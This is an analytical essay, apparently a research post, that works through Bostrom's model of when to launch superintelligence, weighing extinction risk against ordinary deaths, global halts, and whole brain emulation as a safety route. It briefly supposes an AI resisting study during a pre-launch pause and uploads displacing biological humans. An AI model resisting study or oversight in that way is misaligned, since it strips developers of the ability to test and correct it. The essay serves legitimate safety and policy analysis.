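Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would bring death rates at all ages down to those of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries. Between 0.05% and 0.08% of such people die in a year, mostly from accidents and other external causes. At a constant 0.07%, people would live another 1,400 years on average. (A constant rate is fair here, because the whole point of the treatment is that people stop growing frailer with age.)

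If everyone received such a treatment in 2035 and no catastrophe happened, about 7.5 billion of the people alive today would still be alive in 2073, compared with 4.3 billion without it. In 2125, about 7.2 billion would still be alive, compared with about 50 million. If the treatment came in 2045 instead, about 6.8 billion would still be alive in 2073. If it came in 2035 but reached only half of humanity, that number would be about 5.9 billion. A cure that only rich countries could afford would therefore save far fewer people than one that reached everyone.

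The total population would rise too. If births matched UN projections and hardly anyone died, there would be about 13.5 billion people in 2073. People who stayed young might also have children at 60 or 90, which would raise the total further.

Bostrom doubts that AI would cut death rates much before superintelligence itself is in use. New treatments need long clinical trials, and after that it takes years to make them and get them to billions of people. He thinks that a sudden change in death rates around the time AGI becomes possible would more likely be for the worse, because nearly capable systems could make engineered diseases and major wars more likely. But he allows that a real anti-ageing treatment would change the picture a good deal, even if it had not yet arrived. If people knew that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, then waiting 50 years would cost about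 as many lives as waiting

5 + 45 × 0.1 = 9.5 years

does now.

His argument about clinical trials is strong for AI that is a little better than today's, but weaker for a world that has a friendly superintelligence and no finished brain scanner. A system able to work out the update rules of the human brain could presumably make progress against heart disease first. Amodei expects cures to come before uploading. If he is right, most people who survive the arrival of AGI would live until uploading, even if it took another 40 years. Assuming the middle risk and a cure in 2035, about 6.6 billion of the people alive today would still be alive in 2073.

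A long halt would probably rule most of this out, unless it allowed AI systems built only for medicine.

### Fewer births than expected

Birth rates could easily turn out lower than the UN expects. The UN has already lowered its population projections more than once. According to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), the UN projected in 2019 that the population would reach 10.9 billion in 2100 without having peaked. In 2022 it projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and in 2024 a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025) gives a range for 2050 of 8.9 billion to more than 10 billion.

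The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argue that the UN's projections are still much too high. Aris (2026) reports in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* that they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, when the UN projects 9.9 billion. They estimate that a stable world population requires about 2.2 children per woman, slightly above the usual figure of 2.1 because more children die in poor countries, and they think the world's birth rate has already fallen to about that level or below it. In 37 countries with recent data, parents had 9.3% fewer babies than the UN had projected.

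According to a paper abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), no individual country's fertility trend is levelling off, and nothing in an economy pushes fertility back up to 2.1 children per woman. Since families can't have a fraction of a child, a few more couples stopping at one can move a generation's average from 1.8 to 1.3. The evidence for a lower population peak looks good, at least for the next few decades, because the records already show fewer births.

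If the economists are right, just as many of the people alive today would live to see uploading, but they would make up a larger share of a smaller population. The shrinking population could still delay uploading indirectly in the ordinary-pace case. The economists expect it to bring slow economic growth, and a world with slow growth and many pensioners would have less money and fewer young scientists for brain research. This would matter less with AGI, which could do the work of the missing scientists.

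### A collapse to 100 million people?

Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, makes a far more drastic prediction. NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025) reports his view that AI will replace people's jobs, birth rates will then collapse, and only 100 million people could be left by 2300. He points to populations already shrinking in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. Population collapse is also a large theme of his book *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, according to India Currents.

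If the population halved every 30 years from the UN's projected 10.2 billion in 2100, it would be about 100 million in 2300. Thirty years is about one generation, so each generation would have to be half the size of the one before, which takes about 1.1 children per woman. Fertility is already lower than that in Singapore (0.87 in 2025) and South Korea (around 0.8).

That number is possible, but it is not a forecast. The whole world would need birth rates as low as Singapore's for 200 years, including the African countries where women now have almost four children on average. No country has kept birth rates that low for nearly that long, and over two centuries the groups that still wanted large families would make up a growing share of the population.

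The link to AI is the weakest part of Kak's argument. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the worldwide component of fertility peaked in 1978, and that the recent falls have been steepest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer, less educated women. Those falls began long before AI could take anyone's job, and these women are unlikely to be the first people chatbots would replace. AI might still lower fertility further, through unemployment or artificial companions, but the decline in Kak's examples was well under way without it.

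His prediction also has little bearing on uploading. If the halving began in 2100, there would still be nearly six billion people in 2125.

### One AI behind both numbers

The formula with a single N treats the date of uploading as fixed and subtracts the victims of a catastrophe, but a catastrophe would probably change the date too. If AI killed half of humanity in 2032, and the survivors still achieved uploading by 2035 as previously expected, about 3.9 billion of the people alive today would live to see it. If the loss of laboratories and chip factories delayed uploading until 2073, the number would fall to about 2.2 billion, because more people would have died of ordinary causes in the meantime.

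A better version gives every outcome its own date:

expected number alive = Σ pᵢ × N(tᵢ) × (1 − sᵢ).

Here tᵢ is the year uploading arrives in outcome i, and N(tᵢ) is the number of people who would be alive that year without a catastrophe. The outcomes must now include those where nothing goes wrong, so that the probabilities add up to one. If AI also cures ageing in some of those outcomes, N must be higher in them. For extinction, s is 1, so the date makes no difference.

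This matters because fast AI progress tends to bring both early uploading and high risk. In a simplified example with two equally likely worlds, uploading arrives in 2035 in the fast world, and AI kills an expected 50% of people before then. In the slow world, uploading arrives in 2125 and catastrophes kill an expected 1%. When each world is calculated separately, about 3.9 billion people alive today survive until uploading in the fast world and 50 million in the slow one, an average of just under 2 billion.

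Averaging the baseline population and the share killed separately, then combining them, overestimates the number of survivors by almost a billion. The average baseline is about 3.9 billion and the average share killed is 25.5%, which leaves 2.9 billion. The estimate is too high because it combines the early date of the fast world with the low risk of the slow one, and neither world has both.

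## Would delaying advanced AI let more people reach uploading?

In the fast world, AI kills half the people who would otherwise live to see uploading, and in the slow world, almost all of them die of old age first. A moderate delay might let more people reach uploading than either, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom tries to calculate how long a delay would do more good than harm, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He writes that his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions".

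### Now or never

Several writers have compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks the comparison is wrong because people who refuse to play roulette are safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence still grow old and die, so he prefers to compare it to heart surgery.

His simplest calculation allows only two choices: launch superintelligence today or never launch it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where x is the chance of failure, launching gives people longer lives on average if

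(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%.

At a risk of 96%, for example, the average remaining life would be 56 years, 16 more than without superintelligence. That average combines a 96% chance that everybody would die on the day of launch with a 4% chance that people would live for many centuries. When a critic called this a deal that kills 97% of people to benefit the rest, Bostrom replied that it would be "highly misleading" to describe a 97% risk as acceptable. The figure is only the risk above which launching would no longer raise life expectancy.

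The general condition is

risk < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

Here m₀ is a person's chance of dying in a year before superintelligence, and m₁ is the chance after a successful launch. The weights q₀ and q₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after. Someone with a constant yearly risk m lives another 1/m years on average, so q/m is the total value of the life they have left. With m₀ at 1/40, m₁ at 1/1,400 and equal quality, the limit is 97.1%. It rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life without improving its quality, the limit falls to 33%.

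The calculation assumes that everybody gets the treatment, but a commenter on Bostrom's paper suggested that only billionaires might. If 1% of people gained 1,400 years and the rest lived as they do now, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the highest acceptable risk would be 25%. The other 99% would gain nothing, so for their own sake they should not accept any risk. This is a serious problem for uploading, because scanners and chips could be scarce for decades after the first upload.

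### Waiting for a safer launch

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons get better at it. Bostrom adds this possibility by assuming that safety research reduces the risk by a fixed fraction every year. If p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which it falls (about 0.105 for a fall of 10% a year), the best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)].

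The formula gives the delay after which another year of safety research would save as much life as that year's ordinary deaths would take. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls each year by a tenth of its current level, so it drops by two percentage points in the first year. In the model, 2.5% of people die that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so waiting also loses about two points. Waiting therefore gains almost nothing, and the best delay is eight months.

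He then adds three complications. People may care less about the distant future, so he discounts future years of life by 3% a year. Life after superintelligence may be better, so he assumes it is twice as good. People may also value extra years less when they already have many. For example, few would accept a coin toss that either doubled the rest of their life or ended it immediately, even though the toss wouldn't change the average number of years they had left. He uses a typical estimate of this effect from health economics.

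Each column of the table keeps the assumptions of the columns before it. The last row applies the same assumptions to the choice between now and never.

| Starting risk and yearly fall | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | Life also twice as good | Extra years also worth less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling 10% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 2.6 years | Launch now | 1.1 years |
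| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | Launch now | 29 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 80%, falling 1% a year | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years | 32 years |
| 95%, not falling | Launch now | Never | Never | Never |
| Highest acceptable risk, now or never | 97% | 44% | 72% | 61% |

Discounting changes the last row most. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. A successful launch then multiplies the value of a person's remaining life by less than 2, instead of by 35, and the limit drops from 97% to 44%. The often-quoted 97% therefore applies only to someone who values distant years as much as near ones.

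The longest waits come when the danger is great and researchers reduce it slowly. If they reduce it quickly, a few years are enough, and if they can't reduce it at all, waiting achieves nothing. (One entry in the published table is wrong. For a risk of 95% that falls by 1% a year it gives 14.3 years, but as a commenter on Bostrom's paper noticed, the formula gives 31.4.)

### A pause just before deployment

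Safety research probably won't progress at a steady rate. Until AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess how well their methods will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can test it in isolation and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at that point, followed by a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is available today. Researchers cut the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for five more years and 2% a year after that. A starting risk of 20% falls to about 10.5% in the first 16 months. Another year of work would remove only about half a percentage point, so the best pause before launch is 16 months. The best pause is the same if the risk starts at 50%, and a little over six years if it starts at 80%.

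Because research on the finished system is so productive in this model, it can make sense to hurry towards AGI. If AGI would normally arrive in five years and the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to build it immediately and then pause for 16 months, which means launching 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. Bostrom calls this approach "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends heavily on the burst of progress, which nobody has yet observed. Developers must also still be able to pause once they have built the system, with competitors close behind and an AI that may resist being studied.

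Developers could use tests to decide when to end the pause. Bostrom models a series of imperfect tests, which dangerous systems tend to fail. If AGI is available today but nobody knows how dangerous it is, the tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In other scenarios the tests shorten the pause, because developers can launch a system sooner if it keeps passing. The results would be useless if the people in charge had already decided to launch.

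### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die each day, or roughly 62 million a year, which is 0.75% of humanity. If a successful launch of advanced AI would have saved everyone at once, a one-year delay would result in those 62 million deaths. The model's constant annual death rate of 2.5% is more than three times too high for the next few years.

As a first approximation, delaying advanced AI by a year saves more of the people alive today than it loses if it cuts the risk of universal death by more than 0.75 percentage points. If a year of research lowered that risk from 10% to 9%, it would save an expected 83 million people. About 62 million would die during the year, but 9% of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the delay would lose about 56 million people who would otherwise have survived. On average, the delay would leave 27 million more people alive. At higher risks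 a smaller reduction is enough, about 0.4 points if the risk is around 50%, because more of the people who die waiting would not have survived the launch.

The more realistic death rate changes many of Bostrom's results. The table uses his formula without discounting. In the last column, the death rate starts at 0.75% and rises as people alive today grow older, in line with the UN's projections.

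| Starting risk and yearly fall | 2.5% die each year | 0.75% die each year | 0.75% at first, then rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, falling 10% a year | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 20%, falling 10% a year | 8 months | 11 years | 9 years |
| 20%, falling 50% a year | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 4.2 years |
| 50%, falling 10% a year | 9 years | 20 years | 16 years |
| 50%, falling 1% a year | Launch now | 26 years | 10 years |

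The last column is the right one for people alive today. A constant death rate of 0.75% a year would give them another 133 years on average, which is far too long. But that rate is roughly right for a government that decides again each year whether to keep waiting, on behalf of whoever is then alive, because births keep the population from ageing as fast as any one generation does. Such a government would wait longer, and more of the people alive in 2026 would die before it acted.

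A delay of about ten years therefore looks reasonable in cases where the best option under the original model is to launch within months. The result for low risks doesn't change. If AI would kill an expected 1% of people, as in the low-risk case for an early AGI, a delay of more than about 16 months would do more harm than good, even if it removed the danger completely. The result for a late pause also changes little. With a starting risk of 20% and AGI available today, the best pause is still 16 months at the lower death rate, because research slows down so much afterwards.

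### What difference uploading makes

Because Bostrom's argument needs only better medicine, even a reader who thinks that an upload would be a mere copy can accept it.

Uploading with regular backups might let people live far longer than 1,400 years, but including it in the formula hardly changes the best launch date. With a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, even an endless life after the launch shortens the best wait only from eight months to five. When the reward is very large, the best date depends almost entirely on the chance of living to receive it, and uploading doesn't affect that chance until it exists. One commenter on Bostrom's paper called 1,400 years arbitrary and said that a million or a billion would have meant launching immediately in all but extreme cases, but the formula doesn't support that prediction.

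However, uploading would arrive some time after the launch of advanced AI. Delaying AI by a year would also delay the first upload by about a year, and people who die in that extra year would miss it. People alive today will be older by then, so a larger share of them will die each year. By the UN's projections, about 1.1% of them will die each year between 2035 and 2048, and about 1.8% each year between 2048 and 2073. If scanning stays scarce until the middle of the century, a year's delay could therefore cause more than twice as large a share of those waiting to miss uploading as it would now.

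Suppose uploading would arrive in 2035, and delaying AI by ten years would push it back to 2045. Without a catastrophe, about 7.7 billion people alive today would live to 2035 and 6.9 billion to 2045. If AI would otherwise kill an expected 12.5% of people, the delay would have to lower that to about 3% for the same number to reach uploading as without the delay. This would require cutting the risk by about 14% each year for ten years. If AI would otherwise kill 50%, the delay would only have to lower that to about 45%, or cut the risk by just over 1% a year.

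If superintelligence brought a cure for ageing, only deaths before the cure would count, and the yearly loss from delay would again be close to 0.75%.

A commenter on Bostrom's paper objected that better medicine might come without superintelligence, and that the paper never estimates how likely this is. Bostrom agrees that such medicine would justify a longer delay, but notes that progress against ageing has been slow. In the scenario where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 80%, the best pause lengthens from 2.2 to 7.4 years if death rates fall to those of healthy 20-year-olds as soon as AGI exists. His answer is reasonable, but the objection still matters because AI systems built only for medicine could provide some of the benefit with much less danger.

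### The old and the young

An average death rate hides a conflict between people of different ages. Bostrom describes it without giving figures, but his formula can supply some. In rich countries, an 80-year-old has very roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and the chance halves for every eight years younger an adult is. If the launch risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, people who care only about the length of their own lives should prefer these waits:

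| Age today | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 20 | 25 years |
| 30 | 19 years |
| 40 | 15 years |
| 60 | 5 years |
| 70 | 1 year |
| 80 | Launch now |

Superintelligence offers a 20-year-old almost no protection at first, because the new medicine would only keep their risk of death at its current level. They lose very little by waiting until middle age. The 80-year-old woman with the failing heart would lose much more by waiting. Even without heart disease, she should accept a launch risk of up to about 32% today rather than wait another year.

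One commenter complained that Bostrom's paper takes the viewpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". This is close to the truth for death rates, since a 2.5% yearly risk of death is about right for a 72-year-old, while the median person alive today is a little over 30.

Bostrom gives reasons for paying special attention to the old and the sick. Many ethical theories give extra weight to people who are worse off, and those with little time left arguably belong to that group. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose if a launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. He rejects the view that about 70 years make a full life and further years add little, which would favour the young and a longer wait. He argues that people mostly tire of old age when it brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine is supposed to cure.

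A grandmother might want to delay advanced AI for her grandchildren's sake, while they might want to speed it up for hers. Bostrom thinks these wishes roughly cancel out. That seems plausible when both generations are alive, but grandchildren who have not been born yet have no wishes to weigh against hers.

### People who have not been born

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long admired Bostrom's work, objects strongly to leaving future people out. A failed launch would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from existing. Bostrom's earlier writing did much to persuade people that this second loss is enormous, so his new paper shocked Häggström. Häggström regards the paper's statement that it covers only existing people as a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom argue for haste in print and then disown the argument when somebody complains.

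Bostrom replied to similar complaints on LessWrong. He does not hold that only existing people matter, but thinks this view may be part of a more complicated truth and is worth studying in isolation, a common practice in philosophy. He had also planned to study the risk to the species, but left it out because the paper had grown too long. This defence is fair for the models but weaker for the paper's conclusion, which condenses the results into practical advice about when to move fast and when to slow down. Readers could remember that advice without remembering that the calculation left out people who don't yet exist.

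Another critic on LessWrong compared the paper's viewpoint to that of a sociopath who would kill anyone to avoid dying. The critic argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that real governments take an even narrower view, since they spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations and care little about people in other countries. The critic replied that almost any politician would still be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if all existing people lived happy lives.

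The evidence about ordinary people's values is mixed. A commenter who sided with Bostrom pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked a simple question about it. But people can want humanity to continue without valuing trillions of future lives, and a modest preference for that is enough to change the best date for advanced AI considerably.

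One reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. If the extinction risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting eight months maximizes a person's own life expectancy, at 1,120 more years. Someone who accepts 1,008 years can wait 11 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 6%, compared with about 19% after eight months. People willing to give up half their life expectancy could wait at least 28 years in every case the reader tried. These figures are limits on how long people would be willing to wait, not recommendations. Waiting reduces the risk only if safety research makes progress.

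Someone at the other extreme cares only about whether the species survives. Ordinary deaths don't affect the best wait for this person, because new people replace those who die. The remaining danger of waiting is that something other than AI, such as an engineered disease, wipes out humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end it, the best wait with the same starting risk from AI is about 29 years. At 1% a year, it is about eight years. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* similarly concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other risks combined, and to raise it otherwise. With the same assumptions about AI, a wait of about nine years lets the most people alive today survive, while the best wait for the species could be about 29 years.

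### Who should decide?

A heart patient can consent to an operation, but superintelligence would put billions of people at risk, many of whom have never heard of it. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk. He does not require everybody's agreement, which would amount to a permanent ban. He criticises Bostrom's paper for not discussing consent.

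Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued in the discussion of Bostrom's paper that a count of healthy years leaves out other things many people want, such as for their children to be happy, the world to continue, or their society to remain one they understand. He said that a surgeon who ignored everything a patient wanted except a long life would be a bad surgeon. Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision but can still use an analysis of the risks, and that the same analysis is useful whoever should decide about AI. He also thinks AI might help people understand the world better than they do now.

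Both can be right, because calculating the consequences does not settle who has the authority to act on them. But requiring consent could change the date as well as the procedure. If every adult voted according to the table of ages, the median voter, a little over 40, would want to wait about 14 years, until roughly five years later than the date that saves the most lives. Counting lives gives more weight to old people, who are most likely to die during the wait. A majority vote would therefore spare young people a risk they do not need to take, but many older people would die during the extra years of waiting.

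Häggström suspects that most people would find it absurd to be asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, and he expects that few would name a percentage. People who don't want to live for centuries, or who object to uploading on religious grounds, would be running the risk for something they don't value. Under the general condition, they gain little or nothing from the years after a launch, so the highest risk they would accept could be close to zero.

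### The case for a global ban

Bostrom describes Yudkowsky and Soares as proposing a treaty with no end date that would ban advanced AI, the computing facilities needed to build it, and research into better algorithms. They still seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps with help from people genetically engineered to be exceptionally intelligent. They claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody does.

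His model nevertheless supports a long halt if one accepts their view of the danger. If the risk is 99% and research cannot reduce it, the best choice is never to launch. If research reduces the risk by 0.1% a year, the best wait is 58 years, and at 10% a year it is about 16 years. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how dangerous superintelligence is and how fast safety research can progress.

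If a halt delayed uploading until 2125, only about 50 million people alive today would live to be uploaded. An early launch with a 99% chance of killing everyone, followed by uploading in 2035 if humanity survived, would let an average of about 77 million reach it. Almost nobody would take that as a reason to launch. Someone who wants to maximize how many people alive today are uploaded may accept a risk to humanity that nearly everyone else would find monstrous.

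A halt could also fail, and Bostrom lists many ways it might. Research could move to secret military projects or to countries that take fewer precautions. Computers and algorithms could keep improving, so that AI advances abruptly when the halt ends. A pause that came too early could make people unwilling to accept one later, when it would do more good. A worldwide enforcement agency could become tyrannical, or a temporary ban could become permanent because each new set of leaders left the decision to the next.

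One commenter on Bostrom's paper replied that most of these describe failed pauses. A successful pause, the commenter argued, would also stop progress in computing and algorithms, and would last until there was broad agreement that going ahead was safe. Governments already control nuclear materials without a global dictatorship, and large data centres are not much harder to control. This reply answers the fear of tyranny well, but it is weaker against the rest of the list because governments that agree to a halt cannot know in advance that it will succeed. If the work simply continued in secret, 62 million people would die each year while the danger stayed the same or grew.

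Bostrom sees fewer problems with a pause in which the leading company slows down to take extra precautions while it is still ahead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are only a few months, too short for many of the pauses in his tables. The United States and China might instead agree to suspend their largest training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the data centres were idle.

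The estimate of 50 million for a halt until 2125 also assumes that brain research continues at its ordinary pace and that no one who dies in the meantime can be uploaded later. Far fewer people alive today would miss uploading if governments used the halt to finish developing brain emulation, or if technicians could preserve the brains of the dying well enough to upload them later.

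## Would building brain emulations before AGI make survival likelier?

Some writers think that building brain emulations before AGI could protect everyone, including people who never want to be uploaded. The emulated people might help make AGI safe, or might become the first superintelligence themselves. Most versions of the plan call for copying particular people whom others already trust. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of emulation coming first at about 1% or less, so the plan would require slowing or halting AI to give brain researchers time to catch up, speeding up brain research enormously, or both.

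### The case for emulating people first

The main attraction of building emulations first is that nobody would have to work out how to give them human values. Engineers who build an AI from scratch have to train its goals into it and may get them wrong. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity" by comparison, because they would begin with the values of the people they copied. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, brought thirty researchers together near Oxford in 2023 to examine the idea. The institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes emulation as a possible source of software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

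Emulated people could also be copied many times, and might work faster than living people. Salamon imagines an arms race in which the leading country is four years ahead, as the United States was with the atomic bomb. If its emulated researchers ran a thousand times faster, they would have the equivalent of 4,000 years to design safety measures. Their employers could save a copy of a researcher at a productive moment and restart from it at any time.

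*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* discusses a plan by David Dalrymple of Oxford University to upload AI safety researchers and run them faster, and presents it as an alternative to slowing AI or making the researchers more productive. Dalrymple hoped for human uploads before 2040, given unlimited money. He estimated that the microscopes would cost about $120 billion. If a synapse's size and shape turned out to reveal its chemistry, powerful X-ray machines could do the imaging for about $3 billion.

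The claim about speed looks weak today. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on LessWrong, a simulation must advance in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, and all 20,000 chips must finish one step before any can start the next. The calculation for each step takes about 11 microseconds, which fits within the 20 microseconds available at five times normal speed but not the 10 available at ten times. At five times normal speed, a four-year lead would give each emulated researcher about 20 years of subjective time. Each hour of their work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a living expert.

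A more ambitious plan is to make an emulated person gradually more intelligent, in the hope that they keep their human values and can replace AI built from scratch. A more modest one is to study an emulation to learn about human values. According to the memo, there is little need for that, since researchers can interview living people without killing them to scan their brains, and AI models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing.

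### Would emulated people stay trustworthy?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took seriously the argument that emulations would keep human values, but he doubted it. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary, explains that an emulation might be accurate enough to do useful work but not to keep the original person's values. People are also often not very nice, so human nature may be a poor model for something powerful.

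Slightly wrong update rules could also change an emulated person's character, possibly leaving them, in the memo's words, "effectively drunk or insane". Making someone much more intelligent would be a far bigger change, and nobody knows how to check whether the person still has the same values afterwards.

Even a perfect copy would live in conditions that no human has experienced. In a talk summarised in *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024), Maria Avramidou of Oxford University used evolutionary theory to study how emulations' values might drift. For example, if some emulations copied themselves eagerly and others refused, the eager ones would soon outnumber the rest. Avramidou thinks people could shape the emulations' environment to encourage better outcomes, such as cooperation with living humans.

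The memo argues that researchers can see more of what happens inside an AI model than inside an emulation, which seems only partly right. Operators could read every simulated neuron, although they have much less practice interpreting neurons than interpreting AI models. They could also test a person repeatedly from the same saved copy, which would reveal a lot about how that person behaves. But Salamon accepts that moral objections might prevent this. If an emulation is conscious, each restart would erase everything it had experienced since the copy was saved.

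Because accurate emulation could take too long, some supporters prefer cheaper "lo-fi" versions, which use partial brain data and fill in the rest with machine learning. Patrick Mineault, in a talk that Rao summarises, estimated that nearly enough recordings may exist to train such a model. He compared a million hours of brain data to a trillion tokens, the fragments of text used to train a language model. Lo-fi emulations might arrive sooner, but the argument for trusting emulations weakens as machine learning fills in more of the gaps, because there is less reason to think that the result has human values. In the discussion of Dalrymple's plan, participants worried about "humanish" systems that would look and behave like people but work differently inside.

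### Does brain research speed up AI?

Researchers have to understand parts of the brain before they can emulate a whole one, and AI companies could use that partial knowledge first. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that any project able to produce a real human emulation would have produced dangerous AI capabilities some time earlier. For example, an update rule that let an upload learn from a single conversation would also be valuable to anyone trying to build an AI that learns from very little data.

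Salamon had the same worry, because faster computers, better brain imaging and better models of neurons all help brain-like AI as well as emulation. But according to Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI very much. One possible reason is that people could copy a brain without fully understanding the algorithms it uses.

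The memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by about a day. It assumes that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends each year on the relevant neuroscience:

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days ≈ 0.8 days.

The 3% is an average, and the author thinks zero is the most likely figure. This fits how few ideas AI researchers have borrowed from the brain in recent years. But neuroscientists have had little to offer because they have not yet worked out how people learn. A successful emulation project would change that, and its effect per dollar could be much larger than the average for neuroscience.

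The danger would be greatest during a long halt. If governments banned work on AI algorithms but allowed work on brains, emulation research could become the best remaining source of new AI designs. Supporters need the halt to give emulation time, but the halt would then also have to cover some of the research that emulation depends on.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who debated the essay's author, agrees that projects to build a full emulation are probably harmful, but he defends mapping the brain. He thinks the cortex uses much the same learning method throughout, so scientists can already study it in small samples and a complete map would reveal little more. Innate drives such as loneliness come from other regions, where a few thousand groups of neurons each do something different. Scientists characterise about ten groups a year, so the work would take centuries at that rate. A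 map could show them which groups to study first, and might help engineers give an AI something like compassion. His proposal keeps some of the safety benefit of emulation but would not produce emulated researchers.

### Two dangerous transitions

Emulations would not remove the danger from AGI. Salamon describes a world with emulations as unstable because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than living ones. Unless they stopped working on AGI, humanity would face two dangerous transitions, first to emulations and then to AGI.

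Let a be the risk from AGI if it comes first, b the risk from emulations, and c the risk from AGI if it comes after them. Emulating people first is safer only if

(1 − b) × (1 − c) > 1 − a.

If the risk from AGI is 20% without emulations, and building emulations first carries a 5% risk of its own, then the remaining risk from AGI has to be below about 16% for survival to become likelier. If emulations carry a 10% risk, the remaining risk from AGI has to be below about 11%, so the emulated researchers would have to cut it nearly in half just to offset the risk from emulation.

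The possible size of b depends on who controls the emulations and how many there are. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that fast, easily copied uploads could take all the income from biological humans, who would die out unless the uploads chose to support them. People still waiting for a scan would be among the first to die.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They also think much depends on computer security. If computers are easy to take over, thieves could run emulations on other people's machines, and the technology could destabilise relations between countries. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face suggests that computer security is not yet good enough.

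Bostrom had some reasons to expect the second transition to be gentler. A society of emulations would already think quickly, so a new AI would have less of an advantage over it, and the group leading in emulation might be far enough ahead to develop AI without rushing. *Superintelligence 27* reports that he thought emulation would probably lower the risk of the first transition, but that the overall effect was unclear once he included the second.

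### Losing the race

The organisers of the 2023 workshop said their strategy would work only if AGI was not extremely close, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and that effort did not create new dangers. Lisa Thiergart said there that she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, the brain preservation company, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought scanning every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. More than three years later, nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain, and the median forecast for AGI is less than four years away.

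Supporters have kept pursuing the idea anyway. More than 60 people came to a second workshop in Berkeley in 2024, where a group planning a new research roadmap described emulations as potentially "aligned by default". Foresight Institute's *Foresight's 2025 Neuro BCI, WBE, & AGI Workshop* (2025) presented brain technology as a promising response to the threat from AI.

When Schons began studying emulation, he mainly wanted to limit the harm from advanced AI. He thought that AI models might share human values if researchers could transfer thought and behaviour to them directly from brains. He now writes that he is "less certain about this assumption, given the velocity of AI development", and he puts more weight on other benefits, such as medical research. His change of mind deserves some weight because he led the most detailed recent study of the field and had good reason to want the plan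 to work. But the reason he gives is the speed of AI development, which would matter much less if governments stopped that development.

### A halt that could collapse in any month

The memo tries to calculate what early spending on emulation would achieve. Its author sees no useful role for emulations while companies are racing to improve AI, so the calculation begins with a worldwide halt. The halt has the same chance, h, of collapsing in each month. Emulations take T months to build, and they help only if the halt lasts that long. The chance that it does is about

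e^(−hT), where e ≈ 2.718.

Suppose that money spent now would make emulations ready Δ months earlier. This changes the outcome only if the halt would have collapsed during those Δ months, just before the work was finished. The chance of that is about

h × Δ × e^(−hT).

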